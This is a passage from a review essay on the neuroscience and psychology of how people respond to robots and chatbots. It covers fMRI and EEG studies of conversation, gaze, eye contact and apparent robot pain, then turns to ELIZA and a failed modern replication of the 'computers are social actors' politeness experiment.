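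Torubarova and colleagues also examined the 600 milliseconds before participants began to speak. Auditory and visual areas were more active before replies to the human than before replies to the robot. The human was sometimes still talking, but the difference remained when the researchers included only moments when the partner had finished. They suggest that participants were still taking in the human's last words and attending to signs that it was their turn, such as intonation and facial expression, which the robot largely lacked. However, fMRI is too slow to separate moments this close together cleanly, because the responses to the end of an utterance, the pause and the start of the reply overlap heavily.

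The original result for the TPJ may be compatible with the two reanalyses, even though neither found a difference in the mentalizing network. Rauchbauer and colleagues compared whole minutes, and a minute with the human probably contained more talk, because the human's utterances were longer and the gaps between turns were shorter. If the TPJ responds equally to each second of talk from either partner, it will be more active over a minute with the human.

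Another analysis of the recordings gives this explanation some support. *Interpretable prediction of brain activity during conversations from multimodal behavioral signals* predicted brain activity from behaviour during the conversation, such as when each partner was speaking. Its predictions for the left and right TPJ were better than chance with the robot as well as with the human. The reanalyses may also have missed a real difference, since they divided a small data set into short events.

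### Smiles and talk about mental states

To examine whether the partner's facial expression mattered, Chaminade and Spatola used software to score how happy the partner's face looked in each conversation and compared the scores with brain activity in 24 participants. In the right hypothalamus and parts of the right insula, activity rose with the happiness of the human's face but not the robot's. When the analysis took happiness into account, most of the amygdala still showed a difference between human and robot partners, but the hypothalamus no longer did. The original difference in the hypothalamus may therefore have been partly a response to a smiling face.

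This was not a fair test of a robot's smile, because the robot looked much less happy than the human overall. Its expressions were also mostly random, so its smiles rarely related to what the participant had just said. A robot that smiled at the right moments might have a different effect.

Spatola and Chaminade (2022), in *Precuneus brain response changes differently during human–robot and human–human dyadic social interaction*, looked for changes in brain activity over the twelve conversations participants had with each partner. Activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, which lies next to the precuneus, increased with the human but not with the robot. They interpret the increase as a sign of a growing social bond. A simpler explanation is that participants kept learning new things about the human, while the robot kept using the same set of answers.

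What the partner talks about may also affect brain activity. In *GPT-4 can recognize Theory of Mind in natural conversations*, Di Pasquasio, Cavazza and Chaminade (2024) set out to use brain activity to check whether GPT-4 could recognise talk about mental states. In *Using fMRI to assess the social competence of an autonomous conversational robot*, Di Pasquasio (2025) presented unpublished results in which GPT-4o tagged this kind of talk in the Marseille transcripts. When participants listened to the robot, tagged utterances produced more activity than untagged ones in the TPJ, the posterior cingulate cortex and the medial frontal cortex. There was no such difference when participants listened to the human or when they spoke themselves.

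Di Pasquasio suggests that understanding a robot's perspective takes extra effort. But people may already be mentalizing throughout a conversation with another person, in which case a remark about what someone thinks or wants would add little. The tagged utterances, such as a guess about what the advertisers wanted, might also have produced more activity just because they were longer and more informative than some of the robot's other lines, such as "yes" and "no".

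### Chatbot text that readers mistake for human text

In *Implicit Perception of Differences between NLP‐Produced and Human‐Produced Language in the Mentalizing Network*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 people read transcripts in the scanner, which avoided differences in voice, face and timing. Each person read eight text chats between two people and eight between a person and Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020. The chats were similar in length, at about 180 words. After each one, readers rated whether the second speaker was a chatbot or a human. They could not tell the two apart, and on average judged 4.7 of the eight chats of each kind to be human.

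The researchers then looked for differences in the pattern of brain activity rather than its overall level. They used some of the chats to train a program to recognise which pattern of stronger and weaker voxel activity goes with each type of chat, then had it classify other chats. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the program classified | Upper (dorsomedial) mPFC | Right TPJ | Left TPJ | Lower (ventromedial) mPFC |
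|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real author, all chats | 69% | 64% | 47% | 46% |
| Real author, only chats that readers judged human | 56% | 57% | Not tested | Not tested |
| The reader's own judgment | 40% | 40% | 41% | 60% |

Activity in the upper mPFC and right TPJ depended on whether the author really was human, even when the reader had judged both authors to be human. Activity in the lower mPFC depended instead on the reader's judgment. Wei and colleagues link this to the region's role in self-reflection, and suggest that readers who believe an author is human draw on their own experience to imagine what that person is like.

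The effect in the second row is small. Readers judged nine or ten chats to be human on average, so an accuracy of 56% or 57% means they got about half a chat more right than they would have by guessing.

The 40% and 41% in the bottom row are a bigger problem. A region with no information about the reader's judgment should give an accuracy near 50%, but these results are further from 50% than the 56% and 57% that support the main claim. Accuracies this far below chance can result from how researchers divide the data. Suppose a reader judges eight chats to be human and eight to be chatbot, and the researchers set aside four for testing, three of which the reader judged human. The program then learns from five "human" and seven "chatbot" examples. If brain activity doesn't help it tell the two apart, it will tend to answer "chatbot" and get three of the four wrong. Something like this may explain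 the low figures, and it makes a small effect from the same kind of analysis harder to trust.

A second experiment, with 49 readers, Chinese chats and Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce, only partly replicated the finding. Activity in the upper mPFC again distinguished the real authors (57% accuracy), and activity in the lower mPFC again followed readers' judgments (57%). Accuracy in the right TPJ fell to chance (48%), while accuracy in the left TPJ, which had been at chance with the English chats, rose to 60%. There were only two chatbot chats and six human ones, and all the human authors were girls aged 15 to 19, so the program may have detected differences in topic or a teenage style. Only 11 of the 49 readers provided enough data for the crucial comparison between chats that readers judged human, and accuracy in the upper mPFC was 66% in that group.

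In a third experiment, 46 people read chats to answer a question about their content, without knowing that they would later have to judge who had written them. Patterns in the right TPJ still distinguished chatbots from humans with 57% accuracy across all chats, so Wei and colleagues go too far in concluding that brain patterns do this only when readers are trying to identify the author. When the researchers restricted the analysis to chats judged human, accuracy did not exceed chance in either region, but that analysis included only ten people.

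Even if the patterns are real, they may reflect the style of the text rather than a sense of whether a mind produced it. In separate tests, raters' impressions of personality varied more for the chatbots than for the human authors, on agreeableness for Meena and on four of the five measured traits for XiaoIce. Chats with more sensible and specific replies were also rated as more human-like, with a correlation of 0.67. A slightly odd reply takes more work to interpret, and the mentalizing network helps people work out what a speaker means. Current chatbots write far more coherently than Meena or XiaoIce did, so we would need a new experiment to find out whether their text produces any such difference.

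### The same feedback from a person, ChatGPT or a "conscious" AI

In *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (August 2026) kept the messages the same and changed only their supposed source. Each of the 40 participants, mostly women in their early twenties, first had a recorded, in-person conversation with a stranger. They then read that two AI systems, ChatGPT and AICA-2, had analysed a transcript of it. The researchers presented AICA-2 as an innovative AI capable of conscious processing.

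During an EEG recording, participants saw a series of adjectives, each followed by a coloured circle. The colour supposedly showed whether the stranger, ChatGPT or AICA-2 had rated the participant positively, neutrally or negatively on that trait. The feedback was actually random.

The researchers measured two brain responses to the circles. The early posterior negativity (EPN) reflects early attention. It is a dip in voltage toward the back of the head, measured between 270 and 370 milliseconds after each circle appeared. The late positive potential (LPP) reflects slower processing, including of how much something matters emotionally and what it means for oneself. It is a rise in voltage over the middle and back of the head, measured between 400 and 1,000 milliseconds after each circle appeared.

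The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread in the data. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Brain response | Human compared with ChatGPT | Human compared with AICA-2 | AICA-2 compared with ChatGPT | Type of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPN, left side | 0.18 | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.16 | Planned |
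| LPP | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | Planned |
| LPP measured further forward, 400–700 milliseconds | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 | Exploratory |

The EPN on the right side showed no effect of the feedback's source. The best-supported result is that human feedback produced a larger LPP than feedback from either AI. This result comes from a planned analysis and fits earlier experiments on feedback from people and computers. Participants also rated human feedback as more arousing. Positive feedback produced a larger LPP than neutral or negative feedback, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on the supposed sender.

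The evidence that an agent's supposed consciousness affects the brain's response is weaker. Peters and colleagues had predicted a larger response to AICA-2 than to ChatGPT. The left EPN results fit this prediction, but the LPP differed in this way only in the exploratory analysis. In another exploratory analysis, participants who rated AICA-2 as more conscious relative to ChatGPT tended to show a larger EPN difference between the two (a correlation of 0.43 in absolute value). The LPP correlations were close to zero.

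The description of AICA-2 also had only a modest effect on beliefs. Participants rated it as slightly more conscious than ChatGPT (d = 0.37) and far less conscious than the human (d = 2.00). Familiarity could explain the small difference in the EPN just as well. Most participants probably knew ChatGPT, whereas AICA-2 was new to them and came with a usage agreement they had to sign, which may have made its feedback more interesting. The human had an advantage over both systems because participants had met that person face to face. The EPN and LPP reflect attention and evaluation, not mentalizing, so the results don't show whether participants were thinking about the sender's mind.

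### The same language model with a human or an AI label

An experiment at Princeton applies a similar design to live conversation. Metzgar's slides on this work in preparation, *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, describe 23 people who each held 40 spoken conversations in an fMRI scanner. Their partner was always an AI with the same instructions, but it was labelled as either a human or an AI. According to Metzgar's earlier slides, *Thinking Machines or Thinking Minds*, the supposed humans were called Sam and Casey, and the supposed AIs were called ChatGPT and Gemini. Each conversation lasted two and a half minutes.

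The earlier slides cover the first 15 participants. On average, they gave conversations with supposed humans slightly higher scores for quality (3.04 compared with 2.82) and for how connected they felt (2.72 compared with 2.40). All of them said no when asked afterwards whether current chatbots have a mind or are conscious.

Although the labels did not correspond to any real difference between the partners, participants reported that the chatbots repeated phrases or summarised what they had just heard, while the humans seemed more natural and engaging. One could "almost feel" the humans pausing to think. Expectations evidently affected how people heard the same kind of speech.

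The larger group of 23 spoke more words to supposed humans and said "like" more often, but used more language about mental states with supposed AIs. Politeness, hedging and the number of questions did not clearly differ. The three differences all have p-values between 0.026 and 0.041, and with twelve measures, one or two of them could easily be due to chance.

The slides list a comparison of brain activity during human-labelled and AI-labelled speech but include no statistics for it, so the experiment does not yet show whether the label alone changes activity in the mentalizing network. Metzgar instructed the language model to pretend to be human under both labels, and one participant found it strange when a chatbot talked about its own "experiences". This complicates the comparison because words that are plausible from Sam can seem odd from ChatGPT, and a brain response to that oddity would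 be hard to distinguish from a response to the partner's supposed mind.

### Young children and a storytelling chatbot

Young children may still be forming their views about machines, while adults' views are already settled. In a 2025 experiment, 23 children aged five and six made up stories with an AI chatbot, with a parent, and with both together. The researchers used fNIRS to record activity in the upper and lower mPFC, then interviewed the children about what the chatbot and the parent could perceive, know and feel.

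The children attributed more human qualities to their parents than to the chatbot, but they gave the chatbot fairly high ratings for perceiving and knowing things. These ratings did not predict how much back-and-forth the conversation had, but they were related to activity in the right upper mPFC. Children who thought the chatbot could perceive more showed greater activity there when they were alone with it, and less when a parent joined in.

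One interpretation is that these children were working harder to understand the chatbot and that a parent took over some of that work. Another is that they were afraid, since children with more activity in this region while alone with the chatbot tended to report feeling more scared at the end of the session. The link with fear comes from an exploratory analysis, and a few correlations may appear by chance in a study that compares several regions, ratings and conditions across 23 children.

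### Voice, delay and scripted speech

The Marseille analyses all draw on the same 25 people, the same robot and the same few pictures, so their results are not independent. If synthetic speech is harder to understand, every analysis of the recordings will show the effect, and their agreement about auditory areas is weak evidence about other robots. Torubarova and colleagues also point out that the robot's slow replies may have made its speech less predictable, which could increase activity in those areas too.

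The samples are also too small for a lack of difference to mean much. Wei and colleagues calculated that 27 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The two reanalyses that found no difference in the mentalizing network had 22 and 23 participants. A weaker response to a machine in these experiments also doesn't mean that people weren't mentalizing about it, because the comparison was nearly always with a human partner.

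Torubarova and colleagues proposed reducing the delays by having an operator control the robot directly through virtual reality. Digital Futures, a research centre linked to the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, has since described a new fMRI data set called NeuroEngage. Participants in the scanner used a telepresence system to talk with a human-like robot or a human actor.

Di Pasquasio describes a different approach from the Marseille group, a new experiment in which 30 participants talk with partners who all appear as the same robotic head with the same synthetic voice. Sometimes GPT-4o produces the partner's words and sometimes a hidden person does. Participants' beliefs vary separately, so they may think they are talking to a person when GPT-4o is answering, or to an AI when a person is. In these mismatched conversations, TPJ activity should follow what participants believe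 if the region responds to the partner's supposed identity, or who is really answering if it responds to how the partner talks.

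## Do a robot's face, gaze or apparent pain affect people who know it is a machine?

In the game and conversation experiments, researchers mostly tested whether people worked out what a partner wanted or believed. When a robot has a face and a body, people can also see its expressions and movements. The brain starts to process faces and movements before a person has thought about what they mean, so knowing that a robot is a machine may make less difference to this early processing.

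Suppose someone watches a robot turn its head toward a cup and reach for it. The onlooker uses regions toward the back and underside of the brain, such as the fusiform gyrus, to pick out the robot's face and body. The superior temporal sulcus responds to how the head and arm move. Parts of the frontal and parietal lobes are active both when people reach for something and when they watch someone else reach, and they help the onlooker see what the movement is aimed at. Thinking about why the robot might want the cup, or what it might expect to find inside, is a further step that involves the mentalizing network. If the robot traps its hand, the onlooker may also feel for it. This kind of empathy involves the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which is next to the mPFC.

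*Robots As Intentional Agents* (Wiese, Metta and Wykowska, 2017) reviewed how the brain responds to robots. Under some conditions, robots activated the regions for understanding actions as strongly as people did. Robots also activated the medial prefrontal cortex, temporoparietal junction and insula, but no study had found a response there as strong as the response to people.

This is likely because the earlier stages need very little to trigger them. *Distinct Neural Systems Involved in Agency and Animacy Detection* (Gobbini, Gentili and colleagues, 2011) cites evidence that cartoon faces activate a face region in the fusiform gyrus as strongly as photographs of real faces do, and that plain geometric shapes also activate it if they move as though they were interacting. The region responds even though people know the shapes aren't alive. Mentalizing, by contrast, means working out a mental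 state, and people who know they are looking at a machine may see no reason to look for one.

### Faces and movement

Gobbini and colleagues tested this with WE-4RII, a robot built at Waseda University in Japan that could move its eyebrows, eyelids, lips and jaw and turn its cheeks red. Twelve people lay in an fMRI scanner and watched three-second videos of an actor, an actress and the robot expressing fear, surprise, disgust, anger, sadness and happiness. The researchers had modelled the robot's expressions on the actors'.

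Human and robot faces both activated face regions in the outer part of the fusiform gyrus and the right superior temporal sulcus, which responded about equally to the two in a direct comparison. Human faces produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the left anterior temporal cortex and the right amygdala. The right temporoparietal junction showed the same tendency, but only in a patch of 0.14 millilitres, well below the 0.5 millilitre minimum the researchers had set. The robot's face produced more activity in regions that respond to objects and mechanical movement.

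The researchers used a lenient threshold for the direct comparison (p < 0.025, with no correction for the number of places they tested). Even so, they found no difference in the face regions, which makes the similar response there more convincing, although a test with 12 people could miss a small difference. The lenient threshold makes the mPFC result less convincing, because some differences will pass it by chance.

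The robot's expressions were also harder to recognize. Participants identified 51% of them, compared with 84% of the human expressions and about 17% expected from guessing. They also rated the robot's expressions as less intense, at 2.74 out of 5 compared with 3.97 for the human ones. An expression that is hard to read gives people less to mentalize about, whoever makes it, so the weaker mPFC response may have been due more to the robot's unclear expressions than to its being a robot.

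Henschel, Hortensius and Cross (2020), in *Social Cognition in the Age of Human–Robot Interaction*, also concluded that seeing robots generally activates the brain regions for perceiving faces and bodies as much as seeing people does, but activates the mentalizing network less. They compared brain maps from four data sets, including the Marseille conversations, and found that regions specialised for objects were more active for robots than for humans in all four. One data set was unpublished, and the maps showed all differences, including those that did not pass a statistical test. Still, the comparison suggests that people can see the same robot as a face and as an object at once.

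Henschel and colleagues also point out that researchers have almost always compared robots with humans, and rarely with a phone or a pet. A response that is weaker for a robot than for a person could still be much stronger than the response to a phone.

Results for movement are less consistent. In one early fMRI experiment Henschel and colleagues describe, the action regions responded when people watched either a person or an industrial robot arm handle objects. The arm always moved in the same way and at a constant speed, so the response did not require lifelike movement. In two later experiments, these regions responded more to robot-like movement than to natural movement, even when a human performed the robot-like movement. The usual explanation is that unfamiliar movement is harder to predict. If so, extra activity in these regions is not a sign that people find a robot more social.

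*Neural Correlates of Perceiving Animacy in Robotic Objects* (Yizhar, Maimon and colleagues, 2024) used a robot with no face. It looked like a small desk lamp, and its designers had based its movements on creatures such as fish. Thirteen people watched videos of it bending toward them or toward a plant, and the experimenters called it only an "object". People who rated it as more alive also had a stronger response in the visual cortex on the underside of the brain, especially on the left. Everyone saw the same videos, so the differences must have come from the viewers. But a correlation across 13 people might not replicate, and those who found the lamp lifelike may just have watched it more closely.

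It is unclear how much beliefs affect the response to movement. People who watch an action tend to make the same movement more easily themselves. Wiese, Metta and Wykowska cite a study in which believing that the agent was human made no difference to whether this happened. They add that the response to robots can be as strong as the response to humans when experimenters ask people to pay attention to the robot's actions or give them time to get used to those actions. But the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Copy That* (2014) reports research by Richard Ramsey and others in which imitation depended both on the agent looking human and on people believing that its behaviour was human. Perhaps seeing the movement is enough to start the response and belief affects its strength, but these experiments differed in too many ways to settle the matter.

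### Following a robot's eyes

Researchers have better evidence about belief and gaze. In a gaze-cueing task, a face appears in the middle of a screen and its eyes move left or right. A letter then appears on one side, and the participant presses a key to identify it. People usually respond faster when the letter appears where the eyes were looking, and the size of this advantage measures how strongly they followed the gaze.

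In *I See What You Mean*, Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012) used photographs of a woman and of a robot called EDDIE. The eyes looked away from a letter as often as toward it, so following their gaze did not help. Three groups of 23 or 24 people saw the same photographs with different descriptions.

| Description of the woman's face | Advantage from her gaze | Description of the robot's face | Advantage from its gaze |
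|---|---|---|---|
| A human | 14 milliseconds | A robot | 5 milliseconds |
| A human | 14 milliseconds | A robot whose eyes a person controlled | 15 milliseconds |
| A human-like mannequin | 4 milliseconds | A robot | 4 milliseconds |

How strongly people followed the eyes depended on the description they were given, not on the face. They followed the robot's eyes as strongly as the woman's when they believed a person was moving them, and the woman's as weakly as the robot's when they believed she was a mannequin. The same pattern appeared when participants only had to say which side the letter was on. The speed advantage was small compared with response times of about 450 milliseconds, but belief accounted for roughly two-thirds of it. The remaining 4 or 5 milliseconds suggest that moving eyes draw some attention whatever people believe about them.

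*Can the robot "see" what I see?* (2023) reports that people followed a robot's gaze less when a barrier blocked its view of the screens where the targets appeared. They seem to have taken into account what the robot could "see", although the barrier may also have made the direction of its gaze less noticeable. People still followed the gaze to some extent when the robot's view was blocked, but this remaining effect may not be social. The paper points out that arrows also direct people's attention, so following a robot's gaze does not in itself mean treating it as a social agent.

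Wiese and colleagues concluded that people follow gaze more when they take the intentional stance toward the agent. But their experiments, like the older game experiments, did not separate the effect of believing that an agent is human from the effect of believing that it has intentions. No group was told that the robot itself chose where to look, so the results do not show how strongly people would follow the gaze of an AI they believed was looking at something for a reason.

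In an EEG version of the task, beliefs also affected an early stage of vision. According to *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, a 2016 review, the experimenters measured the P1, a rise in voltage near the back of the head, between 100 and 140 milliseconds after the target appeared. When participants believed that a person controlled the robot's gaze, the P1 was larger for targets where the robot had been looking than for other targets. Wiese, Metta and Wykowska report that this difference was smaller when participants believed a program controlled it.

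The experiment shows that people's beliefs about who controls a pair of eyes can affect how they process what they see next. It does not show how quickly people judge the eyes, or that belief acts within a tenth of a second, because the timing starts when the target appears. By then the eyes have already moved, and participants have known all along who was supposed to be controlling them.

Henschel and colleagues describe an fMRI experiment with the same kind of task. The front part of the TPJ, on both sides of the brain, was more active only when people believed that another person controlled the robot. They link this activity to mentalizing, but activity in this part of the TPJ could also reflect attention, since people follow the robot's eyes more when they believe a person controls it. The scan results are therefore consistent with the behavioural result, but they do not show that participants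 were thinking about the controller's mind.

### Eye contact

In an Italian experiment, people followed a robot's gaze more strongly if it had first made eye contact with them than if it had avoided their eyes. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (2024) repeated the experiment in Singapore and found the same effect, with no sign that it differed between the two countries.

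A team at Yale used fNIRS to test whether eye contact with a robot activates the TPJ (*Comparison of Human Social Brain Activity During Eye-Contact With Another Human*, 2021). Fifteen adults sat 1.4 metres from either a member of the research team or Maki, a 3D-printed robot head that could turn, blink and move its eyes. Sounds cued participants to look at their partner's eyes or at a small light. Maki followed a program with the same timing, including a 300-millisecond delay to imitate human reactions. The experimenters told participants the robot's name, said it would do the task with them, and let them watch it being switched on.

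The right TPJ was more active when participants looked at the human's eyes than when they looked at a light. There was no such increase with the robot, Maki. A direct comparison of the two partners showed a medium-sized difference (d = 0.58). Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the robot's eyes when told to, and excluding two people who had looked at them less did not meaningfully change the results.

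Some of the published figures make the result look more certain than it is. The 95% confidence intervals are as narrow as they would be with about 5,000 independent measurements, but the measurements came from only 15 people. fNIRS also cannot reach the mPFC, so the experiment did not measure activity there.

Even if the difference is real, it may not come from knowing that Maki is a machine. Maki had no cameras and did not react to anything participants did. Its eyes could not make the tiny, rapid movements that human eyes make, and the rest of its face hardly moved. The human partner could see the participants and had exchanged introductions with them. A robot that returned people's looks might activate the TPJ, and so might Maki if people believed that someone was watching through its eyes. The Yale team did not test either possibility.

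*The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues, 2025) did vary what participants believed, and compared a human with an AI rather than with a simple program. In an online task, an animated character looked at objects, and participants decided whether it was asking for one of them or only inspecting them. Everyone saw the same character in two blocks of trials. In one block they believed that its gaze came from recordings of human eye movements, and in the other that an AI had generated it. The researchers analysed data from 125 people.

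Eye contact had a large effect, as in an earlier experiment by the same group with human-looking and robot-looking characters. Participants handed over an object in 87% of trials when the character looked at them and in 51% when it did not. When the character also looked at the same object twice, the figure rose to 98%. The supposed source of the gaze had no significant overall effect (p = 0.30).

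| What the character did | Gave an object, believing the gaze was human | Gave an object, believing the gaze was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Made eye contact and looked at one object twice | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| Made eye contact only | 77.3% | 76.6% |
| Looked at one object twice without eye contact | 61.4% | 59.9% |
| Did neither | 39.5% | 41.2% |

Hechler and colleagues emphasise the two middle rows, where the signals were ambiguous and participants gave slightly more often when they believed the gaze was human. The overall pattern across the four rows was significant (p = 0.003), but it was not significant in either block alone. None of the four differences was significant by itself, and the largest was under two percentage points. The abstract makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, because it reports the difference for ambiguous signals without mentioning how small it was or that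 these separate comparisons were not significant.

Beforehand, participants expected the human-based character to communicate better and be easier to interact with. These differences had disappeared after each block, but when participants compared the two characters directly at the end, they rated the human-based one as slightly more natural.

This does not necessarily contradict the results from 2012. Participants in that gaze-cueing experiment had no reason to think about the eyes, and the researchers measured differences of a few milliseconds. Hechler and colleagues asked people outright what the gaze meant, which anyone who knows the convention can answer without considering who is behind it. The descriptions also differed less than in 2012. A character that replays recorded eye movements has nobody controlling it at that moment, whereas the robot in 2012 was said to have a person moving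 its eyes. Hechler and colleagues suggest that people now see less of a gap between humans and AI. That is possible, but testing it would require repeating the older task with an AI description.

### Apparent pain

Seeing someone else get hurt activates some of the same brain regions as being hurt, including the front of the insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex. Experimenters can test for this response to robots by showing people a robot in a situation that would hurt a person. In 2020, Henschel and colleagues still described it as an open question when robots evoke this response as people do. Wiese, Metta and Wykowska report a weaker response to robots in the insula, which would be expected if people credit machines with some ability to plan and act but little ability to feel.

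People may need time to become fond of a robot before its pain affects them. Henschel and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which participants spent time every day for a week with Cozmo, a playful robot that fits in one hand. The researchers scanned participants' brains before and after that week while they watched Cozmo and people apparently experiencing pain or pleasure.

The researchers tested whether a week of companionship with Cozmo would bring people's response to its pain closer to their response to human pain. They used repetition suppression, the tendency of a brain region to respond less when the same kind of thing appears twice in a row. If seeing a person in pain also weakens the response to a robot in pain immediately afterwards, the brain is probably processing the two in a similar way. The researchers found no convincing evidence that the week of companionship brought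 the responses closer, either in the brain or in participants' behaviour.

The study found no evidence that empathy for Cozmo changed over the week, but people may have felt some empathy from the start that stayed the same throughout. A week is also short, and a toy-like robot that plays games may not inspire the kind of attachment that would make its pain upsetting. Brain regions associated with objects were more active for robots than for humans in these scenes, so at least part of the brain's response to Cozmo differed from its response to a person.

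Henschel and colleagues describe a small group of people with rare damage to part of the amygdala. These people attributed human qualities to living things about as much as other people did, but less to inanimate things such as a robot. This suggests that the amygdala helps people see robots in human terms, though it doesn't show that the amygdala makes them feel a robot's pain.

### Sight, belief and text chatbots

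These responses vary in how much they depend on what people see and how much on what they believe.

| Response | What seems to drive it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in face regions | Mostly the sight of a face | Researchers have rarely compared robots with pets or everyday objects |
| Activity in action regions | Mostly the sight of a movement, along with attention and familiarity | Studies disagree about the effect of belief |
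| Judging that a look is a request | Mostly eye contact | Both experiments used characters on a screen, and only the later one varied belief |
| Following gaze | Partly the sight of moving eyes, but mostly belief | Nobody in the 2012 experiments thought an AI was choosing where to look |
| TPJ activity during eye contact | Largely absent with a robot | Maki was very simple and could not react |
| Brain responses to another's pain | Weaker for robots, with no clear change after a week together | The Cozmo experiment tested for change, not for whether people felt any empathy |

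Text chatbots have no face, body or eyes, so the results for face regions, movement and gaze do not apply to them and cannot explain why a user might thank a chatbot or feel that it understands her. The pain experiments do not apply either, because a user can read a chatbot's statement that it is suffering but does not see an injury.

Belief might affect how people respond to text as it affects how they respond to gaze, since people may give more weight to a message when they think a person chose the words, but gaze experiments cannot establish that. Chatbots with an animated face, however, have much in common with the character that Hechler and colleagues used, whose eye contact strongly affected people's judgments even when they believed that an AI had produced it.

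## Do people behave socially toward partners they know are machines?

People were already confiding in a text chatbot in the mid-1960s, even though it had no eyes for them to follow. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program, ELIZA, at MIT. It ran on a mainframe, and users talked to it on an electric typewriter. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on how people and machines converse, including how people interpret and misinterpret what they read, and did not set out to build a chatbot.

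### ELIZA and the secretary

Weizenbaum's (1966) ELIZA program scanned each sentence for keywords. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence and rules for building a reply from the pieces. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", a template picked out "you" and "me", and a rule put whatever stood between them into the reply "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would have treated any other verb the same way. If the program found no keyword, it printed a remark that would fit almost anything or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

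ELIZA's best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly encourages patients to keep talking. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without losing the patient's confidence. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Most of the understanding in a conversation with ELIZA therefore came from the user.

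In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary asked to try the program and, after typing a few sentences, asked him to leave the room. She had watched him work on it for a long time and knew that it was a machine. He took her request as a sign of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. By 1976 he was more alarmed, and wrote that short exposures to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

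The story of Weizenbaum's secretary is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. She asked Weizenbaum to leave while she typed to ELIZA, but he could read what she was typing, and someone writing in a diary might also want her boss to leave. Her request suggests that she was typing something personal, but it doesn't show that she felt understood. In *Weizenbaum's secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) considered whether she was invented or a composite of several users, though they later became fairly sure that they had identified her. They also found several versions of ELIZA's most famous conversation and concluded that someone had tidied it up before publication. That conversation was with a "young lady" whom later writers often confuse with the secretary.

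Weizenbaum had told other users, on their first try, to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one and stay in that role throughout. ELIZA's replies quickly got worse if they didn't. Some users also may not have known that they were talking to a machine. *Smithsonian Magazine* quotes Weizenbaum's 1966 remark that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users' sense of intimacy persisted even after he explained how the program worked. That would be better evidence that people behave socially toward a partner they know is a machine, but it comes from watching students and colleagues in his office, without a comparison group.

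### Being polite to a computer

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford began to study social behaviour toward machines with controlled experiments. They took a finding about how people treat one another, put a computer in the place of one of the people, and checked whether the finding still held. This programme became known as "computers are social actors", or CASA. By the time *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) came out, the group had done 35 studies, some of them on television and other media.

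The best-known experiment tested politeness. Students tend to judge a lesson more kindly when the teacher herself asks for their opinion than when someone else does. In *Are people polite to computers?* (1999), Nass and colleagues examined whether people also give kinder answers when a computer asks about its own performance.

Thirty Stanford undergraduates took part in the text version of the experiment. A computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, students rated how much they already knew about it. They believed the computer used these ratings to choose facts suited to them from a set of 1,000, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order. The computer then gave them a 12-question test, told all of them they had answered the same eight questions correctly, and repeatedly praised its own teaching,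 so the polite response was clearly to praise it too.

Finally, the students rated the teaching and scoring sessions on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm". Ten of them did this on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. The average score was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. Answers also varied less on the same computer. The researchers had expected this, because polite answers tend to be more alike than honest ones.

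Nass and his colleagues had several reasons to think that the students were applying a social rule without thinking. The students used computers every day, and many could program, so they were unlikely to be confused about what a computer was. Little about the machine suggested a person, since it had no face or voice and its text used "this computer" rather than "I" and never mentioned emotions. Reeves and Nass reported that participants in their experiments were unaware of responding socially and thought it would be unreasonable to do so. In a 2000 review of the programme, Nass and Moon argued that neither a sincere belief that computers are like people nor a deliberate decision to treat them that way could explain the results.

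Politeness toward whoever wrote the program doesn't easily explain why the students gave kinder answers on one computer than on the other, since the same researchers would presumably read both sets. The small groups are a more serious problem, because with ten people in each, a few generous students could have changed the averages considerably.

Reeves and Nass concluded from this and other experiments that everyone, including technology experts, responds socially to media, whatever their age or knowledge. If that is right, people who grew up with computers should be just as polite to them as everyone else is.

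### The politeness experiment thirty years later

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) tested this with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Their average age was about 23. The experiment used the original script, facts and test questions, but left out the group who answered on paper.

| | Same computer | Different computer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
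| Original experiment, 10 people per group | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Replication in 2022, 74 and 58 people | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Answers were also about equally varied in the two groups. The original difference corresponds to a Cohen's d of roughly 1.6, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. The replication's d was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.3. A small politeness effect could therefore still exist, but the replication would have detected one near the original size.

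Heyselaar argues that the effect depends on novelty. Most students in the early 1990s used computers for word processing and email, and had rarely seen one do anything resembling social behaviour. A computer that taught and praised was new to them, but unremarkable to students in 2022. Heyselaar adds that later experiments fit this pattern, because researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021.

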